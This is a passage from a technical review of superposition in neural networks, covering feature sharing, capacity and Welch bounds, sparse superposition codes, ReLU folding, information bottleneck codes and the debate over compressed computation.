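where d is the number of features and k̄ the average number active. For their experiment this expression is about 265, but the actual transition differs by a constant factor that depends on the feature values. In layers much narrower than the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to k̄ and depends only weakly on the width. In much wider layers, it grows roughly as k̄² and falls in inverse proportion to the width.

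Making some features more common than others, while keeping the average number of active features the same, raises the critical width because the rarest features are the last to be represented. It also lowers the loss because common features get larger shares of the dimensions and are subject to less interference.

Most of these results come from trained models and an approximation that fits them well. The approximation treats interference as Gaussian noise and assumes that all represented features have the same length and bias. The approximation doesn't prove that the observed arrangements are optimal.

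Guo and colleagues prove that a code without overlap is not optimal for sparse, independent features. If m features each have their own dimension, the model can represent another feature by giving it the opposite direction to one of them. When each feature is active with probability p, this removes an error proportional to p, because the model no longer misses the added feature. It also adds an error proportional to p², because the two features interfere only when both are active. For small p, the error removed is larger than the error added. The optimum therefore includes some sharing, but the proof doesn't show how much or in what arrangement.

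Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for certain sets of directions and limits on the number of active features, a tied ReLU decoder can identify exactly which on/off features are active. A shared code therefore works in these cases, although another code could have a lower squared error.

### Correlated features

Correlations between features can reduce or increase the errors that sharing causes. If two features are never active together, they can share a dimension as an antipodal pair without any errors. Elhage and colleagues found that training tends to place such features in opposite directions.

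Elhage and colleagues also trained models on groups of features that were always active together but had independent values. When a model had enough dimensions, it represented the features in a group at right angles to each other. In a model with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, for example, the features within each group were nearly orthogonal, so almost all the overlap was between groups. With fewer dimensions available, features from the same group lay side by side, and on less sparse data, pairs of them merged into a single direction that stored their sum. These arrangements are again results of training and may not be optimal, since Elhage and colleagues attribute merged features in at least one case to a failure of optimisation.

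Interference can help if the value of one feature predicts the value of another. Suppose two features are always equal, and both have a weight of 0.71 on a single unit. When both have the value f, the unit has the value 1.41f, and multiplying by 0.71 gives f for each. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half is interference from the other, so a linear decoder recovers both features without error, no matter how often they are active.

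Prieto and colleagues describe the general version, in which d features vary together so closely that only m independent combinations of them vary. A linear decoder can then recover all d features from m units, using directions whose squared lengths add up to only m. Filtering out interference with a ReLU typically requires directions with lengths near 1, so their squared lengths add up to about d. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours using the correlations. Keeping the m combinations with the most variance is known to be optimal for a linear autoencoder. For a ReLU autoencoder, Prieto and colleagues offer an argument about weight size and results from trained models.

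In one experiment, ReLU autoencoders were trained on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. Models with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in the same circle as a linear autoencoder does. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed antipodal pairs, and with 12, each had its own dimension. The best way to share dimensions can therefore depend on how many there are, even when the data stay the same.

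Both mechanisms appeared in models trained on word occurrences in Wikipedia text. A linear decoder recovered the months of the year with an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was at right angles to all the others. In a model with 800 dimensions and 10,000 words, the 522 most frequent words had a linear R² above 0.5, while another 4,073 words reached that score only with a nonlinear decoder. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members benefited from both mechanisms. Related words raised the reading for "Beatles", and the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed it when those words appeared without the band's name.

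The results of Elhage and colleagues are compatible with those of Prieto and colleagues because the two groups used different data. When features occur together but have independent values, a decoder can infer little about one value from another, so overlap mostly adds errors. Words in an article about the Beatles, by contrast, are good evidence for each other. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a full mathematical account of when a model will use correlations and when it will filter out interference.

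When a code uses correlations, how well a feature can be read also depends on whether it appears in its usual context. The layer reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text, but close to zero when each word appeared alone. It could reconstruct these words largely because other words made them likely, so a good average score doesn't show that the layer can recover a feature in an unusual context.

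## How much information can a superposed layer carry, and who can read it?

The amount of information a layer can carry depends on how many distinguishable states it has. Superposition doesn't change that number, but it affects which decoders can read the information. With a decoder that works out all the active features jointly, a superposed code can come arbitrarily close to the Shannon limit, the most that a noisy channel can convey reliably. A decoder that reads each feature separately needs a wider layer, often much wider.

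### Counting bits

Suppose a layer has to record which 10 of 1,000 on/off features are active, and every set of ten is equally likely. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets, so identifying one takes about 78 bits. An arbitrary pattern of the 1,000 features would take 1,000 bits, so the saving comes entirely from sparsity. If each active feature also has an 8-bit value, the total rises to about 158 bits.

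Shi and colleagues give the corresponding count for the layer. If each unit's value lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, a layer of m units can carry at most

m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits

With 256 levels per unit, ten units can carry 80 bits, just enough for the 78 needed. Nine units carry only 72, so some sets of features would have to share a state. No arrangement of feature directions can prevent this, because the number of available states doesn't depend on the directions.

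A layer of any width can carry any amount of information if its units have unlimited precision. We can extend the earlier one-unit code h = f₁ + 2f₂ by giving the third feature a weight of 4, the fourth a weight of 8, and so on. The unit's value is then a whole number whose binary digits show which features are active, so one unit stores all 1,000 features without error. This is an ordinary linear code, h = Wf, but the unit needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ distinguishable levels. Other weights could take advantage of sparsity, but the unit would still need 2.6 × 10²³ levels, one for each possible set of active features.

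Noise limits a layer in a similar way. If a unit's signal has P times the variance of its Gaussian noise, its capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P) bits. When P = 1, this is half a bit, so a layer needs about 156 units to reliably encode which ten features are active. When P = 15, it is 2 bits, and about 39 units could be enough. These figures are minimum widths and don't specify how a decoder would find the features.

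### Why nearly orthogonal directions are not enough

When there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. The Welch bound says by how much. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

To see why, put the inner products of all the directions in a table with d rows and d columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries therefore add up to at least d²/m. The diagonal contributes d, so the squares of the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m. Their average is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), and the bound is the square root of this value.

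For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.095. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a code meets it exactly only if every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap and the directions cover the space evenly, as the three directions 120 degrees apart do in a plane.

If somewhat larger overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions can grow exponentially with the width. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a bound for random directions, which implies that 10,000 dimensions have room for about 70 billion directions with no overlap above 0.1. The bound only covers pairs of directions, but a decoder has to deal with sums of them, so the bound doesn't show that such a layer can store 70 billion features.

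Small overlaps can add up. Suppose six active features each overlap by 0.095 with an inactive seventh, all with the same sign. Together they raise its reading to 0.57, so a decoder with a threshold of ½ would report it as active. The pairwise overlaps alone can rule out such errors only if each is below ε/k, where ε is the tolerated error and k the number of active features. By the Welch bound, this requires a width of order k²/ε² when there are many more features than dimensions.

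Directions can also cancel. Ten directions in nine dimensions can be arranged so that every pair has an inner product of only −0.11, but the ten then add up to zero. A layer of 900 dimensions could hold 100 such groups, or 1,000 features, but no decoder could distinguish a group with all ten features active from one with none active.

A linear decoder doesn't need the feature directions to be nearly orthogonal. The directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have an inner product of 0.8, but taking inner products with (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) recovers both features exactly. Each reading direction, or probe, must instead be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that this can work even if all the feature directions are almost parallel. However, it requires longer probes, which amplify noise. In the example above, they raise the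 noise variance by a factor of 2.8.

### How wide a layer each decoder needs

A decoder can recover every permitted input only if no two of them produce the same activation. The difference between two inputs with k active features each has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the encoder must not map any such difference to zero. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, uses a stronger condition called restricted isometry. It requires the encoder to roughly preserve the length of every vector with up to 2k nonzero entries, which also keeps small amounts of noise from causing large errors. A suitable random encoder meets this condition with high probability at a width of order

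k log(d/k)

The decoder can then use sparse optimisation. One version, basis pursuit, picks the feature vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. For the three directions in a plane, if only feature 1 is active with value 1, the candidates are (1 + c, c, c) for any number c. The sum is smallest when c = 0, so basis pursuit correctly returns (1, 0, 0).

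A decoder that applies the same linear map to every input can't search for the sparsest explanation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that, to read all d features within a fixed tolerance on every input with k active features, a width of order k² log d is enough, and a width of order

(k² / log k) × log(d/k)

is necessary. The dependence on k is therefore nearly quadratic instead of linear.

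The lower bound has to hold for every choice of directions and probes, so the Welch bound alone can't prove it. The proof uses the matrix of each probe's response to each feature direction. This matrix has rank at most m, and a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. This applies to every sufficiently large subset of the features, so some probe must respond by more than ε/k in magnitude to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and if those k features are active together, the probe's error exceeds ε.

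Adding a bias and a ReLU hardly changes the required width. The ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so if the output is positive exactly when a feature is active, a threshold on the linear reading would separate active from inactive equally well. In the earlier one-unit code h = f₁ − f₂, the ReLU raised R² from ½ to nearly 1 by making the values more accurate, but when only one feature is active, a threshold on h already identifies it.

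The required width grows quadratically with k when the decoder must work on every input. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a typical input instead. Random directions overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, k of these overlaps have the same sign and add up to an error of k/√m, but their signs usually vary, so the error is closer to √(k/m). A width of order k log d is then enough if the noise on each unit is small.

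The table compares these requirements for a million features with ten active. Specifying which ten are active takes 178 bits. The comparison uses the explicit constants in the two bounds for random directions and assumes no noise.

| Decoder | Width |
|---|---|
| Any decoder, with 256 levels per unit | at least 23 |
| Sparse optimisation, exact on every input | a constant times 115 |
| One linear map, all readings within ½ on 99% of inputs | 1,530 is enough |
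| One linear map, all readings within ½ on every input | 22,100 is enough |

All of these are far below the million dimensions that a code without overlap would need. But with only 1,000 features, the formulas behind the last two rows give about 980 and 11,000, so they guarantee almost no saving when the code must work for typical inputs and none when it must work for every input. The formulas are conservative, so a good code could be narrower. Still, superposition helps a linear decoder most when there are very many features and few are active.

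Vompa's result is probably more relevant to a trained network than the worst case, because a network needs to do well on the inputs it receives. But the result assumes the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. Training can align features that often occur together, so their interference may not average out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same difference between typical and worst cases for a tied ReLU decoder that has to identify on/off features. The decoder can handle up to about m/log d active features in random sets, but only about √m if it has to work for every set.

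All these decoders rely on known feature directions, but a researcher studying a trained network has to estimate them. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) propose using sparse coding to do so. Vompa points out that the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder applies only one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so the limits on linear decoding apply to it. A transformer can in principle carry out iterative sparse decoding over several layers, so it could use features that a standard sparse autoencoder can't read, although this doesn't show that trained transformers do.

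### Half a bit per neuron

The 178 bits read from 1,530 units in the table come to only 0.12 bits per unit. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) calculates how much better a simple decoder can do if it is allowed to make mistakes. The networks in the paper store a sequence of tokens, such as letters. Each token has a different random direction at each position in the sequence, and the network's activation is the sum of the directions for the tokens it has received. To find the token at a given position, the decoder compares the activation with every candidate token's direction at that position and picks the most similar. In the terms used here, each combination of token and position is a feature, and exactly one feature is active per position.

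For a given alphabet, retrieval accuracy depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio √(m/n), where n is the number of tokens stored. The most the decoder can retrieve is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron with 27 possible tokens and over 0.5 with large alphabets. An earlier estimate was about 0.11 bits per neuron because it relied on an approximation that was accurate only when retrieval was nearly perfect.

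By Frady and colleagues' formula, a layer storing tokens from a set of 27 carries the most information per neuron at about six neurons per stored token, but the decoder then identifies only about two thirds of the tokens correctly. Getting 99% right takes about 23 neurons per token, which lowers the rate to about 0.2 bits per neuron. The maximum rate is therefore useful only if a later stage can correct the errors.

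The rate stays low because the decoder treats the other tokens as noise. In a very large alphabet of D tokens, the most similar wrong candidate is typically about √(2 ln D) standard deviations above the average, so a token needs about 2 ln D neurons to stand out. Each token conveys log₂ D bits, so the limit is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per neuron. The neurons in this model have no noise, so the limit comes from the decoder, not the layer.

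Frady and colleagues also trained the encoding and decoding weights by gradient descent, keeping the network's recurrent weights random and fixed. Accuracy rose to the level predicted for random codes but no higher, and training for too long could reduce it. The trained network still decoded each position with a linear map, so this result doesn't rule out better performance with another kind of decoder.

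They also set many of the entries in the random directions to zero, so that each neuron helped represent fewer tokens. Accuracy didn't change until all the entries were zero, because the signal and the interference shrank together. This decoder is therefore equally accurate whether the neurons are highly ambiguous or respond to far fewer tokens.

### Superposed codes that approach the Shannon limit

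Sparse regression codes, also called sparse superposition codes, have a similar structure but much better decoders. They are designed for channels with Gaussian noise. The sender and receiver share a large dictionary of random columns, divided into sections. The sender encodes a message by picking one column from each section and transmits the sum of those columns. The columns correspond to feature directions, and the transmitted numbers correspond to the units of a layer.

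For example, 512 sections of 512 columns make a dictionary of 262,144 columns. Choosing one column from a section conveys 9 bits, so a message has 4,608 bits. At a rate of 1.5 bits per unit, the message takes 3,072 units. A code that stored a separate codeword for every message would need 2⁴⁶⁰⁸ codewords, whereas this one builds each codeword by adding columns.

Barron and Joseph (2010), in *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size*, proved that superposition codes can have an exponentially small error probability at any rate below capacity, with a number of columns that grows only as a power of the message length. Their least squares decoder picks the combination of columns whose sum is closest to the received signal, but a direct search would have to go through every combination.

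A practical decoder has to avoid this search without reading each section separately. With many equally strong sections, a decoder that reads each one by treating the others as noise can extract at most 0.72 × P/(1 + P) bits per unit, where P is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. The table compares this limit with the channel's capacity, both calculated from the Gaussian formula.

| P | Bits per unit, each section read separately | Capacity in bits per unit |
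|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| No noise | 0.72 | unlimited |

The simple decoder treats parts of the message as noise. It loses little when channel noise is high, because most of the disturbance comes from the channel anyway, but it misses most of the information when channel noise is low.

Joseph and Barron (2012), in *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability*, use an adaptive successive decoder to overcome this. The decoder first identifies the columns that stand out most clearly and subtracts them from the received signal. This reduces interference for the remaining sections, so more columns stand out in the next round. The error probability is exponentially small at any fixed rate below capacity. *Capacity-achieving Sparse Superposition Codes via Approximate Message Passing Decoding* (2015) proves that,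 at any fixed rate below capacity, the error probability of another iterative decoder vanishes as messages get longer. The computation this decoder needs is proportional to the size of the dictionary.

The codes get closer to capacity with longer messages and larger dictionaries. At high signal-to-noise ratios, Barron and Joseph (2010) advise in *Toward Fast Reliable Communication at Rates Near Capacity with Gaussian Noise* making the logarithm of the section size at least as large as the capacity, so that the code achieves at least a constant fraction of capacity. This means at least four columns per section for a capacity of 2 bits per unit, and at least 1,024 for 10 bits.

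These codes show that individually ambiguous units can form an optimal code in Shannon's sense. In the example with 512 sections and P = 15, one unit carries only about 0.001 bits about which column the sender chose from a given section. But this ambiguity doesn't make the code efficient, because here too rotating the axes would change the units without affecting the error rate.

This case is also idealised. The code uses exactly one column per section, all columns in a section are equally likely, and the decoder knows the dictionary and can take many steps. In a trained network, some features are far more common than others, and the next layer has only one step to read them.

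### Comparing dimensions with bits

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, ask how many dimensions per feature an optimal code would need, and compare the answer with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Suppose that each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a value that takes H bits to specify. Their formula for the optimal compression rate is

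R = (1 − S) + [−S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)] / H

The first term covers the values of the active features, and the second covers which features are active. When S = 0.9 and H = 16, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.47/16, or about 0.03, so R is about 0.13. An optimal code for 1,000 such features would therefore need about 130 dimensions. With more precise values, the second term shrinks and R approaches 1 − S.

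This calculation turns bits into dimensions by assuming that each unit in the layer has the same precision as an input feature. Each feature here contains 2.07 bits on average, and a 16-bit unit can carry 16, so the ratio is 0.13. With 8-bit units the ratio would be 0.26, and with 32-bit units it would be 0.065. R therefore predicts a width only if the precision of the units is known.

Marshall and Kirchner report that the formula fits the number of dimensions per feature in the toy models well, except in "sticky" regions, where a model keeps the same robust but less efficient arrangement over a range of sparsities.

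The fit is weaker evidence of optimal coding than it seems. At S = 0.9, the formula would put about 230 features in 30 dimensions, with 23 active on a typical input. If the directions were random and the active values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the interference in a linear readout would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A tied ReLU decoder couldn't recover values to 16 bits, or even to 1 bit, with that much interference. The formula may describe how many features the toy models represent to some degree, but an optimal code would let a decoder recover them almost exactly.

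Marshall and Kirchner also suspect that efficient codes are hard to interpret. They describe a network whose last layer contains only the result of a calculation that is easy to do but believed to be infeasible to reverse. Anyone who could quickly recover the input from that layer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, on which some encryption depends. This shows that a compact layer can be unreadable in practice. But the difficulty comes from the calculation and would be the same if the layer stored each digit of the result in its own unit.

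Their argument about dropout gives a better reason for spreading information over units. Dropout is a training method that sets a random fraction D of the units to zero. If a code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction D of the remaining information, so a capacity of C falls to about C(1 − D)ᴺ after N layers. With D = 0.2 and five layers, 33% is left. A network that corrects the errors at each layer can keep about C(1 − D), or 80%, however many layers there are.

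Marshall and Kirchner prove this limit by comparing dropout to a channel that erases symbols and marks where they were. If a code never uses the value 0, every zero marks a lost unit, and avoiding 0 removes only one of the code's levels. They also trained an autoencoder with dropout and found that the estimated information in its layers did not decay exponentially.

A network could add redundancy without ambiguous units by keeping several copies of each feature, but mixing features can take fewer units. Suppose four units each hold one feature and a fifth holds their sum. If any one unit is lost, the decoder can calculate its value from the other four. Keeping a second copy of every feature would take eight units. The fifth unit is ambiguous alone, since many combinations of features have the same sum. With a dropout rate of 0.2, two or more of the five units are lost 26% of the time, so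 a code that approaches the 80% limit has to spread its checks over many more units.

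## Does the ambiguous-channel result carry over to neural networks?

The result carries over only in part. The principle that units with tight limits shouldn't repeat each other makes sense for any code. But folding suits one signal spread over several noisy channels. A superposed layer stores many features in few dimensions, and its units are ambiguous because each one adds several features together. A network can also fold a signal, but this takes more than one layer and a nonlinear readout, and it helps only if noise or rounding limits the units.

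### One signal or many features

Bauer and Bialek have biological networks in mind and don't discuss artificial ones. The comparison in the table does not come from their paper or any other source.

| | Ambiguous channels | Superposed layer |
|---|---|---|
| What the code carries | One signal | Many features, few of them active |
| Limit | Bits per channel | Width |
| Noise | Independent on each channel | Usually none |
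| Source of ambiguity | Folding: several values of the signal give the same output | Mixing: several features change the same unit |
| What resolves it | Other channels | Other units, plus sparsity |
| Reader | An ideal decoder | The next layer |
| Measure of success | Information about a relevant variable | Error in the feature values or the network's output |

In the channel problem, several channels carry one number, and the main waste is repetition. But a neural network layer with 1,000 features and 100 units has too few units to keep the features separate, so the main difficulty is interference.

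The limits also differ in what they can explain. A limit in bits applies to each channel, so it matters which quantity each channel carries. Rotating the axes doesn't change the width, so a limit on width can explain why feature directions overlap but not why a particular unit responds to a particular set of features.

Folding and mixing leave different kinds of uncertainty. If a folded unit rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as s goes from 0 to 1, an output of 0.6 means s is either 0.3 or 0.7. If a unit adds two features, an output of 0.6 could come from any pair of values that sums to 0.6. Sparsity reduces these to two likely pairs, in which one feature is 0.6 and the other is zero.

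The folded channels in Bauer and Bialek's model must together determine the signal whatever its value, without relying on sparsity. But when a layer mixes more features than it has dimensions, its units can together determine the features only if those features are sparse or correlated.

We can also describe a folded channel as a mixture. Each branch gets its own feature, which equals the channel's output when the signal is on that branch and zero otherwise. The channel is the sum of these features, and no two are ever active together, so mixing them causes no interference. Another channel still has to indicate which feature is active. Features in real networks are rarely mutually exclusive, so a superposed layer makes errors that a folded code avoids.

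### Folding with ReLUs

A single ReLU unit can't fold a signal that it reads directly. It computes ReLU(ws + b), which is flat on one side of a threshold and either rises or falls on the other. A fold requires two such units and a later unit that subtracts one from the other. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this example for a signal between 0 and 1:

hat(s) = ReLU(2s) − ReLU(4s − 2)

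Up to s = 0.5, the second ReLU is zero and the output rises as 2s. Above 0.5, the second ReLU grows twice as fast as the first, so the output falls as 2 − 2s. The output is never negative, so a ReLU unit in the next layer can pass it through unchanged.

Applying the function twice doubles the number of branches to four, so hat(hat(s)) equals 0.8 when the signal s is 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) shows that k applications of a function with one peak produce 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks, and so 2ᵏ branches. Ten layers with two units each can therefore produce 1,024 branches.

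A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to do the same. Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), explains why depth is so much more effective. When two piecewise linear functions are added, the result has at most as many pieces as the two have in total, while feeding one into the other can multiply their numbers of pieces.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect for inputs with several dimensions. For example, folding a plane along both axes places its four quadrants on top of each other, so the next layer applies the same computation to all four. This benefit of folding is unrelated to saving capacity, so a folded unit in a trained network is not necessarily a sign of efficient coding.

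Repeated folding also requires large weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's complexity by the size of its weights instead of the number of units. By this measure, the complexity of the repeated hat function grows exponentially with the number of folds, even in a deep network. If we scale the hat function down so that it peaks below 0.5, the input to the next hat never reaches the turning point, and further layers only shrink the original function. Training methods that penalise large weights should therefore discourage codes with many branches, although a single fold has low complexity.

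### A linear probe gains nothing from a symmetric fold

A linear probe is a linear decoder fitted to read some property from a network's activations. Suppose the signal s is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and one unit holds hat(s). This unit has the same value at s and 1 − s, so its correlation with the signal is zero. The probe's best estimate of s from this unit is therefore always 0.5, even though the unit's value narrows s to two candidates.

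Adding a unit that rises steadily with s doesn't help the linear probe use the folded unit. The folded unit is uncorrelated with both the signal and the other unit, so the best linear decoder gives it a weight of zero. In the earlier example, with noise of 0.05 on each unit, the linear decoder's error is 0.049 with or without the folded unit. Two plain copies of the signal would give an error of 0.035, while a nonlinear decoder that handles the fold properly gets 0.028 from the pair that includes the folded unit.

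The correlation is zero only because the signal's distribution is symmetric. If low values are more common, with a probability density that falls linearly to zero at s = 1, the correlation is 0.61. A probe would then detect some information, but the unit would look like a noisy version of s, and the probe would not reveal the fold.

A nonlinear reader doesn't have to be complicated. Let C₁ be the unit that tracks s and C₂ the folded unit, and let a = (1 − C₂)/2, which is the signal's distance from the turning point at 0.5. For a large constant K, such as 10, the estimate

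½ − a + ReLU(K(C₁ − ½) + a) − ReLU(K(C₁ − ½) − a)

is ½ − a when C₁ is clearly below 0.5 and ½ + a when it is clearly above. For example, if s = 0.8 and noise changes C₁ to 0.77 and C₂ from 0.40 to 0.38, the estimate is 0.81. Two ReLU units followed by a linear readout can therefore undo one fold, which is well within the abilities of an ordinary layer. More branches need more units.

A linear decoder does worse on a symmetric fold than on the earlier one-unit code for two sparse features, where it can still explain half the variance of each feature.

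### When a network has a limit in bits

Without noise or rounding, a single unit could identify the signal, and folding a second one would have no benefit. Bauer and Bialek's result is relevant only when something limits how precisely the network can distinguish a unit's values.

Rounding activations is enough to give an ambiguous unit an advantage. Suppose the network rounds every activation to one of four levels. Two units that only rise with the signal have three thresholds each, so together they divide its range into at most seven intervals. If one unit's level instead shows which quarter of the range the signal is in, and the other unit has four branches, one for each quarter, they can distinguish 16 intervals. With 256 levels per unit, the maximum is 511 intervals for two rising units and 65,536 for a rising unit and a folded one. The folded unit would then need 256 branches, which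 eight hat functions applied one after another can produce.

The saving also depends on where the network loses precision. In Bauer and Bialek's model, every channel receives the signal directly, and noise enters after the fold. A folded unit in a network receives the signal through earlier layers, and each hat doubles any error already in its input.

Suppose that each hat adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to its output. One hat has a slope of 2, so it locates the signal within a branch to 0.5σ. Two hats have a combined slope of 4, but the second also doubles the noise from the first, so the error is 0.56σ instead of 0.25σ. With more hats, the error approaches 0.58σ. Repeated folding therefore gives no extra precision if every layer is equally noisy. It helps only when the early layers are more precise than the final unit.

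Dropout limits information in another way, and it favours repetition over folding. With a dropout rate of 0.2, both copies of a duplicated signal are dropped only 4% of the time, while the unit that resolves the ambiguity in a folded code is dropped 20% of the time.

### The cost decides whether directions overlap

Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, study a problem closer to a network layer. The signal has several components, and each unit reads a weighted sum of them plus noise:

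zᵢ = wᵢ · s + noise

The signal and the relevant variable are jointly Gaussian, and for that case a linear code of this kind solves the information bottleneck problem.

In the standard solution, the directions are at right angles and the most informative one gets the least noise. If capacity is scarce, the code uses only that direction. It adds a second direction once the relevant information that the first could still gain falls to the most that the second could supply. For instance, if the two directions could supply at most 3 bits and 1 bit, the code adds the second once the first conveys 2 bits.

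Galstyan and colleagues point out that codes with overlapping directions can be just as good. A direct calculation gives an example for a two-component signal, standardised to have the same variance in every direction. Two units at right angles, with signal-to-noise ratios of 15 and 1, carry 2 bits and 0.5 bits about the signal. If both units instead have a ratio of 8 and their directions are 29 degrees apart, one on each side of the direction that had the ratio of 15, they determine the signal as precisely as the first pair in every direction. Together they therefore also carry 2.5 bits about the signal, and the same information about the relevant variable as the first pair. Each unit alone carries 1.58 bits, and their total of 3.17 bits exceeds 2.5 because the units partly repeat each other.

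Joint information can't decide between these codes, so the choice depends on what single units cost.

| Cost | Right angles | 29 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| Total bits carried by the units separately | 2.5 | 3.17 |
| Total signal-to-noise ratio | 16 | 16 |
| Sum of the squares of the units' bits | 4.25 | 5.02 |
| Largest number of bits in one unit | 2 | 1.58 |

A fixed penalty per bit favours right angles. If no unit can carry more than 1.6 bits, only the overlapping pair is possible. Galstyan and colleagues suggest that a penalty nonlinear in information may favour overlap, and the last row is an extreme case of this. But the third row shows that the penalty may have to rise quite steeply to do so.

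The same penalty per bit has opposite effects on ambiguity in the two problems. With one signal, it favours folding because folding makes the outputs more nearly independent. With several Gaussian components, right angles make the outputs independent, so the penalty favours less overlap. Bauer and Bialek's argument is therefore against repetition, and avoiding repetition leads to ambiguous units only in some problems.

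Units whose directions are at right angles aren't necessarily interpretable either. Galstyan and colleagues apply their method to a mass on a spring driven by random forces. When friction is low and the task is to predict the mass's state a quarter of a period ahead, the most informative unit adds position and velocity with equal weights. The other unit subtracts them, so both units respond to both quantities even though their directions are at right angles.

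Gaussian components are never sparse, and the method gains no benefit from using more directions than the signal has dimensions. It explains when overlap is harmless or useful within a layer that is wide enough, but can't explain superposition.

### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer also has to compute new features, which can take far more width than storing them. The standard example is AND, which is 1 if two on/off features are both active. Shi and colleagues review the two main theoretical results.

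Hänni and colleagues (2024) show how one layer can make the ANDs of all pairs of features readable at once. They connect each ReLU unit to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it becomes active only if at least two of its features are active. A linear decoder then reads the AND of two features by averaging the units connected to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 units, and each unit has a 5% chance of being connected to each feature. A typical unit is then connected to about 50 features and responds to any of about 1,200 pairs of them. About 25 units are connected to both features of a given pair. If only features 1 and 2 are active, all the units connected to both have the value 1, so the decoder correctly reads 1. When it reads the AND of features 1 and 3, it gets about 0.05 instead of 0, because about one in 20 of the units it averages is also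 connected to feature 2. The decoder can therefore read nearly 500,000 ANDs from 10,000 highly ambiguous units, at least on average.

Guaranteeing a small error for every pair takes more units. For a fixed number of active features out of d and an error of at most ε, the required width grows at most as (log d)⁸/ε² if the layer receives each feature on its own input, and roughly as √d/ε² if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These formulas describe growth for very large d and are not practical estimates. At a million features, (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion.

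Adler and Shavit (2024) set a more demanding task, in which an architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs, depending on its weights. A layer can store which of the d′ outputs are active with a width of only about log d′, if few are active at once. But computing those outputs takes a width of at least about √(d′ log d′) when depth and precision are fixed. They also give a construction with a width of about √d′ log d′ for inputs with at most two active features.

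The lower bound comes from counting the possible orders of the outputs. A million outputs can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways, so specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits, which the weights must store. If one square weight matrix with 8-bit entries stored them all, the layer would need to be about 1,500 units wide.

Hänni and colleagues' widths can be smaller because their layer computes one fixed list, namely all pairs, so its weights don't have to specify an arbitrary choice. Bauer and Bialek's theory has no similar constraint. It limits the bits that pass through each channel but allows any shape of response. In a network, the weights have to specify the response, so a code that uses its units efficiently could still need many weights to compute.

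Errors also build up when a network computes in several steps. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. They claim that a width of roughly n^(2/3)k² is then enough, for almost all inputs, to compute circuits with n features in each layer, at most k of them active. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this claim is only a proof sketch.

Being able to read a computed feature from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues find that suitable random one-layer networks make all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A probe for an AND could therefore succeed even if training did nothing to produce that feature.

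### The compressed-computation dispute

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Elhage and colleagues trained an early example, a network that computes the absolute values of sparse features. Separate circuits would take two ReLUs per feature, but the trained network shares units among features. If one unit wrongly raises an output, another can push it below zero, where a final ReLU removes the error.

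Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for 100 sparse features with only 50 ReLU units. The network also had a fixed random embedding and a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. They took this as evidence that the network computed more functions than it had units.

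Bhagat and colleagues disagreed with the original interpretation. They showed, as Shi and colleagues explain, that the residual connection and the embedding change the target to ReLU(f) + Mf, where the matrix M mixes the features slightly. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network already trained with the mixing. The network had apparently gained by fitting the mixing term. This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, although the curves come from single training runs and the full mechanism remains unclear.

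Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. In their main model, each of the 100 features is zero with 98% probability and otherwise has a random value between −1 and 1. The output is a linear function of 50 ReLU units, which have no biases.

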